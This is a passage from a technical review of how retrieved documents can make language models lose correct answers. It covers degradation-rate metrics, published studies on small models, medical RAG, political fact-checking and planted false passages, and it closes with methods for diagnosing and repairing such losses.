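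With correct documents, all four models score nearly perfectly, so the NDR can't distinguish them. With false documents, the ranges for Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-32B are far apart, so Opus was clearly more robust even though its exact NDR is unknown. Qwen3-32B lost at least 64 percent of the answers it had right closed-book, compared with at most 32 percent for Opus, so the gap isn't explained by one model having fewer right answers to lose. Closed-book knowledge and resistance to false documents are evidently separate abilities.

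These ranges can't be used to predict how models would do with documents from an ordinary search. Yang and colleagues had a language model write the documents from the test questions, so the correct documents state the answer unusually clearly and the false ones contradict it directly.

Zhou and colleagues measured the misleading rate, the share of correct closed-book answers replaced by a planted wrong one, for more of the 2026 models. They used two prompts, one that lets the model rely on its own knowledge when the documents conflict with it, and one that tells it to put the documents first even when they seem mistaken. On TriviaQA, averaging over three positions of the false statement within the passage gives these rates:

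| Model | Own knowledge allowed | Documents first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 15.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.3% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 9.8% | 19.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10.4% | 22.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 13.2% | 22.6% |

The prompt affects the misleading rate more than the choice among most of these models does. Telling the model to prioritize the documents more than doubles the rate for GPT-5.6 and nearly triples it for Kimi-K3. The models' ranking also changes with the prompt. Kimi-K3 has the second-lowest rate under one prompt and the fourth-lowest under the other, while Qwen3.8-Max moves in the opposite direction.

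Averaged over the study's seven commercial models, accuracy with correct passages was almost the same under both prompts, so it would not have revealed the difference.

### What a fair ranking requires

Zhou and colleagues warn against ranking models by their misleading rates alone, because each rate covers a different set of questions. In one of their checks, one model answered 220 of 300 questions correctly closed-book, and another answered 198 of 300. If both models received the same questions, they could have had as few as 118 correct answers in common.

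The conditional loss rate has the same problem. In this invented comparison on 500 questions, both the NDR and the conditional loss rate favor the model that is worse on the questions they share:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book | 300 | 400 |
| Lost with retrieval | 21 | 40 |
| NDR | 95.8% | 92.0% |
| Conditional loss rate | 7.0% | 10.0% |
| Lost from the 280 questions both knew | 20 (7.1%) | 15 (5.4%) |

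The large model looks worse because it also knew 120 questions that the small model didn't, and it lost 25 of those.

A ranking should use the same questions and documents for every model and show closed-book accuracy, the conditional loss rate and the gain rate beside the NDR. It should also give the loss rate on the questions that all the models answered correctly closed-book. This last figure shouldn't replace the others, because the shared questions will tend to be easy and a very weak model can leave too few of them to be useful. Comparing models two at a time keeps more of the questions.

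Each model also needs its own rerun flip rate, because some models' answers vary more than others' even when the input stays the same. Without these rates, Cao and colleagues' charts can't distinguish a model that is often misled by documents from one that is merely inconsistent.

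## Studies in which retrieval lowered accuracy

In some published tests, models answered fewer questions correctly with retrieval than without it. Only average scores are available for most of these tests, but the drop in accuracy still gives a minimum for the degradation rate.

### Small models

Small models are cheap and can run on a phone or laptop, and developers often hope retrieved documents will make up for what these models don't know. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) tested this with five models of 360 million to 8 billion parameters. The test used 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA, with a sample of 500,000 Wikipedia passages as the corpus.

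The main test compared closed-book answers with answers given using either an embedding retriever's passages or an oracle passage, which contained the correct answer. The main results cover the 756 of 1,000 questions for which the corpus had an oracle passage. With the retriever's passages, Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model in this part of the study, no longer correctly answered 51.2 percent of the questions it had answered correctly closed-book. With oracle passages, the figure was 41.6 percent.

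Those are conditional loss rates, and converting them to an NDR requires the share of questions the model knew. Pandey puts that share at 18.5 percent, which gives a degradation rate of 0.185 × 0.512, or 9.5 percent, and an NDR of about 90.5 percent. However, the 18.5 percent appears to describe all 1,000 questions, while the loss rate describes the 756. The published percentages, together with the total number of errors, are enough to work out the counts for the 756:

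| Model | Right closed-book | Lost / gained, ordinary retrieval | NDR | Lost / gained, oracle passage | NDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 11 | 11 / 0 | 98.5% | 11 / 0 | 98.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 86 | 55 / 31 | 92.7% | 49 / 67 | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 125 | 67 / 39 | 91.1% | 57 / 81 | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 166 | 85 / 47 | 88.8% | 69 / 86 | 90.9% |

The NDR ranks these models in reverse order of the share of right answers they kept. The 7B model kept the largest share but has the worst rate. The 360M model has the best rate (98.7 percent if calculated from its share of known answers among all 1,000 questions), even though it lost every answer it had right and gained none.

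With ordinary retrieval, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 22.0 to 16.9 percent. These averages show only that answers to at least 5 percent of the questions got worse, but the counts show that 11.2 percent did. With oracle passages, accuracy rose by 2.2 points even though the model got two in five of the questions it had answered correctly without retrieval wrong.

### How far to trust the small-model results

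Pandey scored by exact match, so an oracle answer that began "According to the context, the Eiffel Tower was constructed" and gave the right date counted as an error. Models are more likely to use such wording when given a context, so some of the recorded losses are probably differences in style. Accepting wordy and partly matching answers would raise the 7B model's oracle score from 14.6 to about 21 percent on questions it couldn't answer without retrieval. Pandey gives no equivalent figure for the questions the model could answer without retrieval, which determine the NDR.

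The prompt may also have contributed. It told the models to answer based on the provided context, and 24 percent of the 7B model's errors with oracle passages were refusals. Pandey tried a prompt that allowed models to rely on their own knowledge, but accuracy rose only from 12.0 to 12.5 percent, compared with 19.5 percent without retrieval. That test used mainly the 3B model, which seldom refused, so a more permissive prompt might do more for the 7B model.

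The corpus covered only about 2 percent of English Wikipedia, so ordinary searches mostly failed. Pandey reports that the top five passages contained the answer for 16.3 percent of the questions. That figure seems to be an average that includes a third dataset, PopQA, for which the searches found no answers and which the main test left out. The rates for Natural Questions and HotpotQA were 28.2 and 20.8 percent, an average of 24.5 percent, which is still low. For a product with search this poor, improving the search would be a higher priority than its NDR.

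Pandey chose each oracle passage because it contained the answer's text, so the oracle condition may not have fully removed that problem. For a question whose answer is "Denmark", any passage that mentions Denmark could qualify, even if it doesn't answer the question. Dropping the 15 percent of oracle passages with the lowest scores changed accuracy by at most one point, so those passages don't explain the result.

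Four of the five models ran with each parameter compressed to 4 bits, which saves memory but can reduce quality. Compression can't be the whole explanation for the lower accuracy, because the fifth model, Llama 3.1 8B, ran at 16 bits and also got worse with retrieval. Its accuracy on 200 questions from Natural Questions fell from 24.0 percent to 17.5 percent with the embedding retriever and to 16.5 percent with BM25, so its NDR was at most 93.5 percent and 92.5 percent, respectively.

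Pandey concludes that the presence of a passage, rather than its quality, lowers accuracy in models below 7B, because ordinary and oracle passages caused statistically indistinguishable losses. This evidence is thin, since the 1.5B and 3B models both lost fewer answers with oracle passages, and with only 86 and 125 known answers, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The difference was significant for the 7B model.

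### Expert review of medical answers

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) tested stronger models with more reputable documents in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. They had 18 medical students, residents and fellows make 80,482 judgments about a typical medical RAG system. The paper first appeared in November 2025, and they have since revised and extended it.

Half of the 200 questions came from patients and half from practice material for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered each question twice, once closed-book and once with 16 passages from a collection of research abstracts, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia. For each question, the researchers listed the facts that an adequate answer must include, and the experts checked every passage against the list. Only 21.8 percent of the passages supported any of those facts, and for 31 percent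 of the questions, none of the 16 passages did.

The experts who graded the answers didn't know which ones had used retrieval. They found no false statements in 68 percent of GPT-4o's answers without retrieval and 62 percent of its answers with it, so at least 12 of the 200 answers went from error-free to containing an error. For Llama, the error-free share fell from 39.5 to 38.5 percent, so at least two answers changed in the same way.

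This measure is strict, since the graders judged about 20 statements per answer and a single false one fails the whole answer. The share of GPT-4o's individual statements that were true fell by only 1.6 points. The graders also disagreed fairly often about what was true, with a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.51 out of 1. By McNemar's test, a difference of 12 answers would be statistically significant only if fewer than 38 answers in total had switched between passing and failing, and that total can't be worked out from the averages.

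The experts' completeness checks link the losses more directly to the search. When no passage supported a required fact, Llama's coverage of such facts fell from 46.7 percent closed-book to 39.4 percent with retrieval. When a passage did support the fact and Llama cited it, coverage rose from 51.9 to 57.1 percent. GPT-4o's results followed the same pattern with smaller changes. Both models left out some facts that they had stated closed-book but that the documents didn't mention.

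Some passages also introduced errors. When one patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the retriever returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer. In another case, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used that dose but hadn't examined its safety.

### A repaired medical pipeline

Kim and colleagues then changed two parts of the system. To improve the search, they had the model first answer the question closed-book, and the system searched with that answer and its reasoning instead of the original question. To remove unhelpful passages, they trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on 3,200 of the experts' relevance judgments and used it to screen the top 256 results. The answering model received the original question and up to 32 of the remaining passages. If none remained, it answered without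 documents.

They tested the repaired system on 2,374 new questions from five medical benchmarks:

| Model | Closed-book | Ordinary RAG | Repaired RAG | Minimum degradation, ordinary RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | 69.9% | 73.3% | 0.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | 70.3% | 72.0% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | 70.7% | 73.3% | 1.4% |
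| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | 75.6% | 77.8% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% | 2.6% |

Ordinary RAG lowered accuracy for six of the nine models. The repaired version was more accurate than ordinary RAG for all nine models and more accurate than closed-book answering for seven. The two strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, each scored 1 point lower with the repaired version than with closed-book answering. For GPT-5.4, that 1-point drop could be chance, but the 2.6-point drop with ordinary RAG was clearly significant.

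A model with a zero in the last column can still have lost accuracy on some questions. On MedQA, one of the five benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67.2 to 63.6 percent with ordinary RAG, so at least 3.6 percent of its answers there went from right to wrong. The average doesn't show this loss because the model gained 9.2 points on another benchmark. Even the repaired system lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score on MMLU-Pro from 77.5 to 75.4 percent.

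The researchers also tested the models on 1,278 case puzzles from the JAMA medical journals, where the task is to give a diagnosis or the next step in treatment. GPT-5.4 scored 85.4 percent closed-book, 80.4 percent with ordinary RAG and 84.4 percent with the repaired version. Its NDR with ordinary RAG was therefore between 80.4 and 95.0 percent. The scores of the two Llama models and GPT-4o changed little with ordinary RAG and were 2 to 5 points higher than closed-book with the repaired version.

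Retrieval did better on 2,019 real dermatology consultations, where the models had to list possible diagnoses without a set of options. Llama 3.1 8B's first suggestion matched a recorded diagnosis 8.2 points more often with ordinary RAG than closed-book, and 10.5 points more often with the repaired version. The larger Llama improved only with the repaired version, by 5.3 points. Hospital rules kept the proprietary models out of this test, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 would also have improved.

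In a blinded review of 40 of these cases, dermatologists found that the smaller Llama missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six cases under each of the three conditions. The repairs improved average performance without reducing these most serious errors, but 40 cases are too few to detect a modest change.

Even with the repaired search, 36.3 percent of the passages that Llama 3.1 8B cited on a sample of the JAMA cases were irrelevant. Searching with the model's first answer can also reinforce a wrong guess. In one pediatric case, the model's first answer was parvovirus, and the search returned passages about parvovirus but no evidence for the correct diagnosis, the tick-borne infection ehrlichiosis.

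Kim and colleagues suggest that the strongest models gained nothing because they already knew most of what the documents contained. They point out that hospitals mainly want RAG for information a model can't have learned, such as a new guideline, a local protocol or a patient's own records. The study's benchmarks contain little information of this kind.

### A wider medical comparison

In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) gave up expert review to run a broader test. They tested five open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten medical datasets, using four retrieval methods and four document collections. Two collections, PubMed abstracts and medical textbooks, were expert sources. The others were Yahoo Answers and HealthCareMagic, a set of patients' questions with doctors' replies. The models received five documents per question.

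The paper describes the effect of retrieval as typically within 1 or 2 points. This is true of the seven datasets with long answers, scored by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. The best average gain for any model was 1.18 points. Such a small change in average word overlap is weak evidence of how many answers became less accurate.

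Several multiple-choice results were much worse. Mistral 7B's accuracy on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, fell from 72.6 percent to an average of 61.3 percent across retrieval methods when it was given PubMed abstracts. Its degradation rate was therefore at least 11.3 percent of all questions, or nearly one in six of those it had answered correctly without retrieval. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the medical part of MMLU, a general exam benchmark, fell from 83.7 to 74.0 percent with documents from HealthCareMagic.

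With documents from HealthCareMagic, Llama 3.1 70B's average accuracy on three multiple-choice datasets fell from 86.4 to 82.3 percent, although the paper describes the larger models as staying within 1 or 2 points of their closed-book accuracy. On MedQA, the model scored 81.1 percent with medical textbooks and 91.7 percent with Yahoo Answers. Yahoo Answers is unlikely to be that much better than textbooks for licensing-exam questions, so something other than the documents' content, such as how the program read the models' answers, may have affected the scores.

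The closed-book scores raise a similar doubt. Nourbakhsh and colleagues report 80.8 percent on MedMCQA for Llama 3.1 8B, while Kim and colleagues report 52.8 percent for the same model and dataset. The teams drew different samples of questions, but samples of 1,000 and 500 are too large for chance to explain a 28-point gap. They must have prompted the model or scored its answers very differently. If the 80.8 percent baseline is too high, the losses calculated from it are too large.

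In a smaller experiment, Nourbakhsh and colleagues picked 100 yes/no/maybe questions for which an LLM judge considered the documents from every retrieval method sufficient. Llama 3.1 70B answered 41 correctly closed-book and 66 with BM25, while Qwen2.5-72B fell from 38 to 35. Adding 20 unrelated documents cut the Llama model's score to 26, so it lost at least 15 of its 41 closed-book correct answers. Guessing among three options would get about 33 right, so some of those 41 were probably lucky guesses, which are easily lost.

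### Political claims and Reddit posts

In the medical studies, the documents were mostly accurate but often irrelevant. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studied a source containing real misinformation. In its benchmark, RAGuard, the model must say whether each of 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates is true or false. The fact-checking organization PolitiFact had already rated the claims. The researchers collected the corpus of 16,331 Reddit documents by searching Google for each claim's keywords.

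All eight models did worse with retrieval than without it:

| Model | Closed-book | One document | Five documents | Minimum degradation, five documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 56.9% | 52.7% | 49.7% | 7.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5% | 59.4% | 61.4% | 1.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 59.1% | 58.9% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1% | 56.7% | 57.6% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 1.4% |
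| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 5.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 12.2% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 0.5% |

Accuracy fell even though the prompts warned the models that the documents might be unrelated or wrong. The o4-mini fall with five documents is a difference of about 14 claims, which could easily be due to chance, but DeepSeek R1's fall of 12.2 points is unlikely to be.

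A model that knows nothing about a claim will still be right about half the time when there are only two possible verdicts. Some of the lost and gained answers were therefore lucky guesses, and the paper doesn't report how often verdicts changed when the same test was rerun, which would suggest how many.

Zeng and colleagues also gave the models only misleading posts, and every model scored below 50 percent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 36.0 percent. A post counted as misleading if GPT-4 reached the wrong verdict after reading it alone, so the test used only posts that had already misled a model, which makes the low scores less informative. The test also covered only the 788 claims that had such a post, so subtracting a model's score from its closed-book accuracy on all 2,648 claims doesn't give a valid minimum for the losses.

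The results with one and five documents don't have that problem, because the retriever searched the whole corpus without using the labels. They are a fair estimate for a system that checks political claims only against Reddit. A sensible fact-checking product would also search news reports and official statistics, and the experiment can't show whether retrieval would then raise accuracy instead of lowering it.

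People seem to handle the posts better. On 64 of the claims, two people with little knowledge of politics did better with the documents than without them, and two experts did about as well with them as without. Four people are too few for a firm comparison, but their results suggest that the posts don't make the task impossible.

### Laboratory safety

Accurate, authoritative documents can also make a model's answers worse. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests knowledge of laboratory safety with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios in which models must identify hazards and predict what could go wrong. When the researchers added a standard RAG system that searched safety material from the US workplace-safety agency OSHA and the World Health Organization, most of the models became noticeably less accurate, including some strong ones.

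The researchers attribute this to "contextual distraction", in which correct passages draw the model away from small details in the question that determine the right answer. This is plausible for safety scenarios, where a general rule about storing solvents might lead the model to overlook the one detail that makes a particular bench dangerous. However, a strict prompt or a poor search could also lower accuracy, so the drop alone doesn't establish the mechanism.

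The paper presents its main retrieval results in a chart, so readers can't determine the minimum loss exactly. *Contextual Distraction* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, notes that the models were also dated by the time the paper appeared in a journal in January 2026. It recommends having the model answer first, then retrieve documents and reconcile its answer with them.

### Why these results look worse than those on general questions

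Cao and colleagues found an NDR above 75 percent for every model on mostly general questions. The results above overlap with theirs when expressed as NDRs. Qwen2.5-7B had an NDR of about 89 percent in Pandey's test, and GPT-5.4 had one of at least 80 percent on the JAMA cases. Qwen2.5-7B still became less accurate, because retrieval corrected its answers to only 6.2 percent of the questions.

Differences in the documents searched explain some of the difference in gains. Cao and colleagues searched Wikipedia, which answers many of their questions, whereas Pandey's corpus lacked most of the relevant articles and RAGuard's consisted of Reddit posts. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of the corpus directly. On the JAMA cases, their repaired system was more accurate than closed-book answering when it searched all of their sources, but less accurate when it searched only Wikipedia.

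The scoring method also affects how large the losses appear. Exact match probably exaggerated the losses Pandey measured, because it rejects a correct answer in a longer sentence. The LLM judges that Cao and colleagues used would have accepted one.

The effect of model strength is harder to isolate, because stronger models also have higher closed-book accuracy, and that alone can turn a gain into a loss. Suppose that ordinary RAG makes every model lose 7.3 percent of its right answers and corrects 8.2 percent of its wrong ones. The expected changes on the JAMA cases would then be close to the real ones:

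| Model | Closed-book accuracy | Expected change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.5% | −2.0 | −0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | −3.1 | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.4% | −5.0 | −5.0 |

The two rates were chosen to fit the first and last rows, but they also match the middle rows to within the study's margins of error. GPT-5.4 may therefore be no easier to mislead than Llama 3.1 8B. It may just have more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. Other combinations of rates would also fit, including some in which GPT-5.4 is harder to mislead but gains less from the documents.

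Kim and colleagues could distinguish these cases by publishing how many answers each model lost and gained, since they ran every model on the same questions with and without retrieval. How much each factor contributes to the gap between fields remains untested. Measuring this would require an experiment that used the same models, prompts and scoring on both general and specialist questions, with closed-book reruns for each.

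## Finding why right answers were lost and repairing the cause

Researchers have studied four main causes of lost answers: instructions to answer only from the documents, passages that cover the subject but lack the answer, passages that contain false statements, and long inputs. An evaluator should find the cause before changing the system, because each cause needs a different repair, and a repair for one can add to the losses from another. For example, a model that abstains whenever its documents seem insufficient will give fewer wrong answers drawn from related passages, but it will also decline questions it could have answered without documents.

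### Rerunning the lost questions

The most direct way to find the cause is to ask the lost questions again with different text in the prompt. Five conditions are enough for most purposes:

- no documents, with the ordinary closed-book prompt
- unrelated documents, taken from searches for other questions
- the documents the retriever actually returned
- an oracle passage on its own
- neutral text as long as the retrieved documents, with no names, numbers or facts that could serve as an answer

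The instructions should stay the same in every condition except the closed-book one. The evaluator sorts the replies into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and counts an empty reply as an abstention.

Each question needs several runs per condition, because random variation will have caused some of the losses. Suppose the evaluator runs the 25 lost questions from the 500-question example five times in each condition, with these invented results:

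| Condition | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 104 | 1 | 20 |
| Unrelated documents | 45 | 72 | 8 |
| Retrieved documents | 30 | 55 | 40 |
| Oracle passage | 112 | 3 | 10 |
| Neutral text | 48 | 70 | 7 |

The many abstentions with unrelated documents and neutral text suggest that the instructions are causing the model to abstain. Neither kind of text contains a competing answer, and the model answers most of these questions correctly without documents. But the model gives 40 wrong answers with the retrieved documents and only 8 with unrelated ones, so something in the retrieved passages is also misleading it. The evaluator should correct the instructions first and then repeat the test, because other weaknesses are hard to detect while the model mostly abstains.

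When one cause dominates, the results should look roughly like this:

| Likely cause | Unrelated documents | Retrieved documents | Oracle passage | Neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use only the documents | Abstains | Abstains | Right | Abstains |
| Passages that lack the answer | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| False passages | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Long input | Wrong if equally long | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
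| Chance | Often right | Often right | Right | Often right |

Near misses and false passages produce the same pattern of results, so someone has to read the passages to tell them apart. If the model fails even with an oracle passage, one known to contain the answer, the evaluator should check whether the response was marked correctly and whether the reference answer is out of date before concluding that the model is at fault. The model may also be poor at using documents of any kind, like the small models that Pandey tested.

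The same conditions are worth running on some questions that the model got right both with and without retrieval. If unrelated documents make the model abstain on those too, the instructions put many more answers at risk than the 25 already lost.

### Finding the passage responsible

An evaluator who suspects the retrieved passages can change them one at a time. Jain and Vedam (2026) did this in *CUE-R* to measure how much each passage contributed to an answer. They removed a passage, replaced it with one that didn't support the answer, or duplicated it. On 200 HotpotQA questions, the small open model Qwen-3 8B answered 58.5 percent correctly with the original five passages. Removing a key passage lowered accuracy to 28.5 percent, replacing it lowered accuracy to 27 percent, and duplicating it made no difference.

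Jain and Vedam were looking for passages that help, but an evaluator can make the same changes to find one that harms, by checking whether the right answer returns. Replacing a passage with neutral text is better than deleting it, because deletion also shortens the input and moves the other passages.

Changing one passage at a time can miss a cause that two passages share. Jain and Vedam found 51 questions for which the search had returned at least two supporting passages. In 13.7 percent of these cases, the model still answered correctly when either passage was removed, but failed when both were. The same can happen with misleading text. If two passages mention that the Olympic committee chose Chicago for the 1904 Games, the model can still be misled after one is removed. Giving the model each passage alone would show that both are misleading.

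### Instructions to use only the documents

Fasolino showed that an instruction can completely suppress the answers a model learned in training. The prompt told a small Llama model to answer only from its three passages and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". When the passages were true but off-topic, the model abstained in all 147 runs, although it could answer most of the questions without any passages. The runs covered only 37 different questions, but the result was so uniform that more were hardly needed.

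With passages from the normal search, the model no longer correctly answered eight questions that it had answered correctly without documents. The search had missed the relevant passages for all eight. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, the model answered "San Francisco 49ers" without documents and "Not enough information" with them.

Some refusals are harder to spot. *MuninAI* (2026), a paper on a system that research groups can run on their own computers, reports that all three models it tested did worse with five retrieved abstracts than without them. When the right document was missing, the models treated its absence as evidence that they couldn't answer. On 162 of 199 questions, the model ended its turn without a final answer, so a search for phrases such as "I don't know" would have missed most of the problem.

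A prompt may have this effect without forbidding outside knowledge. Yigit-Sert told GPT-4o to use the retrieved passages to answer, and the model lost 28 right answers even with passages meant to be accurate. Yigit-Sert also rated how definite each wrong answer sounded, from 0 for hedged or uncertain to 2 for assertive. GPT-4o's wrong answers with false passages averaged 1.607 points higher than its wrong answers with the supposedly accurate ones. Since no rating can exceed 2, the 28 lost answers must have averaged below 0.4, which means that most of them, at least 17, must have been rated 0 as hedged or uncertain.

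The obvious repair is to let the model use its own knowledge. Zhou and colleagues, in their RAG-Stress study, gave two 8B models the same 500 questions under both their documents-first prompt and the one that allows own knowledge:

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers replaced by a planted error, documents first | 64.5% | 63.8% |
| Right answers replaced by a planted error, own knowledge allowed | 50.5% | 54.2% |
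| Wrong answers corrected by accurate evidence, documents first | 70.4% | 73.0% |
| Wrong answers corrected by accurate evidence, own knowledge allowed | 72.4% | 72.9% |

The permissive prompt saved many right answers, and the small differences in corrections could easily be due to chance. In a separate check, Zhou and colleagues reworded both instructions twice, and the permissive versions still reduced the harm by 8 to 12 points. But the accurate evidence in these tests stated the answer, and the permissive prompt might lose more corrections when the evidence is harder to interpret.

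Shen and colleagues also used a permissive prompt: "When the context is unhelpful, answer it with your own knowledge." They suggest that earlier studies found larger losses because those studies' prompts lacked such an instruction. Still, every model they tested did worse with distracting passages than with none. Permissive wording also barely helped the 3B model in Pandey's test.

Some products have good reason to keep the strict instruction. An assistant that answers questions about a company's refund policy shouldn't answer from what the model learned in training about refund policies in general. A company that keeps the instruction accepts losing some right answers, and the only way to lose fewer is to improve the search.

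### Passages that lack the answer

For *Astute RAG*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) collected ten passages from Google Search for each of about 1,000 questions. Roughly 70 percent of the passages did not directly contain a correct answer. For most of the models tested, answers with and without retrieval conflicted most often when only one passage in ten contained the answer. Conflicts were much rarer when none did. The researchers suggest that when the web has little on a question, a search tends to return irrelevant text rather than incorrect answers.

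*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested how much harm a single sentence can do when it matches the question but lacks the answer. Four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters answered trivia questions twice. Tran then asked each model up to 150 of the questions it had answered correctly both times, adding one sentence presented as a retrieved note. This was the sentence BM25 ranked highest among those that lacked the answer in documents about the question. Accuracy fell from 100 percent to 65, 78, 30 and 78 percent.

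Those figures probably overstate the harm the same sentence would do in an ordinary RAG prompt. The note arrived after the model had answered, so the model may have treated it as a hint that the answer was wrong. Elsewhere in the study, Tran challenged Qwen2.5-7B's answers without suggesting alternatives, and the model gave up 71 of its 119 right answers. When Tran simply asked again, it gave up 5. A run with an unrelated sentence would show how much of the harm came from the note's content and how much from the interruption.

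In the RAGSTRESS study, Yang and colleagues replaced the content of documents with filler on the same topic, and accuracy fell by at most 5 points from its level with correct documents. This small drop doesn't show that uninformative passages are almost harmless, and it is weak evidence about near misses, because the filler must often have left the answer in place. Llama 3.1 8B scored 89 to 97 percent with the filler, compared with 42.3 percent closed-book, and text without the answer couldn't have raised its score that much.

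#### Filtering passages

A filter removes poor passages before the model reads them. Yoran and colleagues used small natural language inference (NLI) models, which judge whether one text implies another. They found that these models could identify irrelevant passages and make the system more robust without changing the model that writes the answers.

A useful filter has to check whether a passage answers the question, not just whether it covers the same subject. A filter that checks only the subject will keep the Chicago passage. A stricter one should reject it, because choosing Chicago to host the Games doesn't imply that Chicago hosted them. But a strict filter may also discard passages that supply one step of a longer argument, and answering questions that draw on several articles requires such passages.

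To estimate how much an ideal filter could help, Tran admitted only passages that contained the reference answer. With one passage per question from TriviaQA, the measured harm for Llama 3 8B fell from 17.9 to 3.8 percent, and the net improvement rose from 15.9 to 27.4 answers per 100. On HotpotQA the benefit was mixed. A working product doesn't have the reference answers, so its filter has to estimate relevance, as the one in Kim and colleagues' repaired medical system did.

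#### Training with distracting passages

Developers can also train a model on examples in which the documents don't help. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned five open models of 7 to 33 billion parameters to answer questions from supplied passages. They trained some versions only on helpful passages, and for others they replaced 20 or 50 percent of the passages with distracting ones but kept the correct answer as the target.

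Training only on helpful passages made the models somewhat more dependent on the passages they read, mainly on the easier datasets. Training with 50 percent distracting passages nearly eliminated the harm on three of the five datasets, and the models used helpful passages just as well as before. The result is less impressive for one of those three, because its questions were about Amazon products that the models knew little about, so they had few right answers to lose.

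The training worked less well on questions that need several passages or follow from an earlier conversation. Shen and colleagues suspect that the models needed more examples to handle the longer inputs. Yoran and colleagues, who trained models on when to use retrieved text, did report improvements on questions with several steps.

### False passages

A false passage is the most obvious threat to a right answer, and researchers have usually studied it by planting errors. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, wrote 1,294 questions on subjects including drug doses, sports records and recent news, and altered the answers in the documents to different degrees. For example, they changed a number by 20 percent or made it ten times larger, and replaced a name with a similar or an absurd one.

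The first three columns of figures below cover cases where the model's closed-book answer was right and the document was wrong. The last covers the reverse:

| Model | Kept its right answer | Adopted the false one | Gave another answer | Kept its wrong answer when the document was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 5.1% |
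| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 4.1% |

These early-2024 models relied far too heavily on the document. Llama 3 adopted the document's false answer less often than GPT-4o but lost more right answers overall, because it more often gave an answer that was neither the right one nor the document's.

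Plausible errors in the documents did more harm than absurd ones. GPT-4o, when asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, answered 20 mg on its own, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It switched to 45 mg when the document gave 45, but kept its original answer when the document gave 300. Models were also more likely to adopt the document's answer when they had assigned a low probability to their own.

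Later studies show that the form of the error also matters. Yang and colleagues compared documents that consistently gave a wrong answer with documents they had altered to include a contradiction. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74.7 percent with the consistent errors and 89.2 percent with the contradictions. Three of the other four models also did better with the contradictions, perhaps because a contradiction is a clue that something is wrong.

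All five models did much better with the mixed collection, even though about 79 percent of the passages they received were corrupted. Half of the corrupted versions, such as those with the filler or with numerical typing errors, were not meant to change the right answer. If the search returned every version equally often, only about 40 percent of the passages would have supported a wrong answer.

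Counting abstentions separately from wrong answers also changes the diagnosis. Fasolino took answers that were right with accurate passages and found that 72 percent became wrong, counting abstentions as wrong, when all three passages contained an error. But across all runs with three corrupted passages, the model repeated a planted error in only 15.2 percent and abstained in 62.9 percent. Because it had been told to answer only from the documents, it mostly responded to false evidence by refusing to answer.

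Fasolino also found that the program for planting errors often failed. When set to change a number in all three passages, it succeeded in only 6 percent of cases because most passages had no suitable number. Anyone running such a test should record which passages actually changed.

### Why planted errors look worse than an ordinary search

Tests with planted errors use passages that are more misleading than those an ordinary search usually returns. Every question comes with a false passage, and the error concerns exactly the fact the question asks for. The passages are also usually clearly written. Six reviewers checked 1,000 of Zhou and colleagues' edited passages, and 88.1 percent were fluent, supported the planted answer, kept the original relation and didn't reveal the right answer.

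The expected loss from a cause depends on how often it occurs as well as on the harm it does:

loss from a cause = share of known questions affected × share of those answers lost as a result

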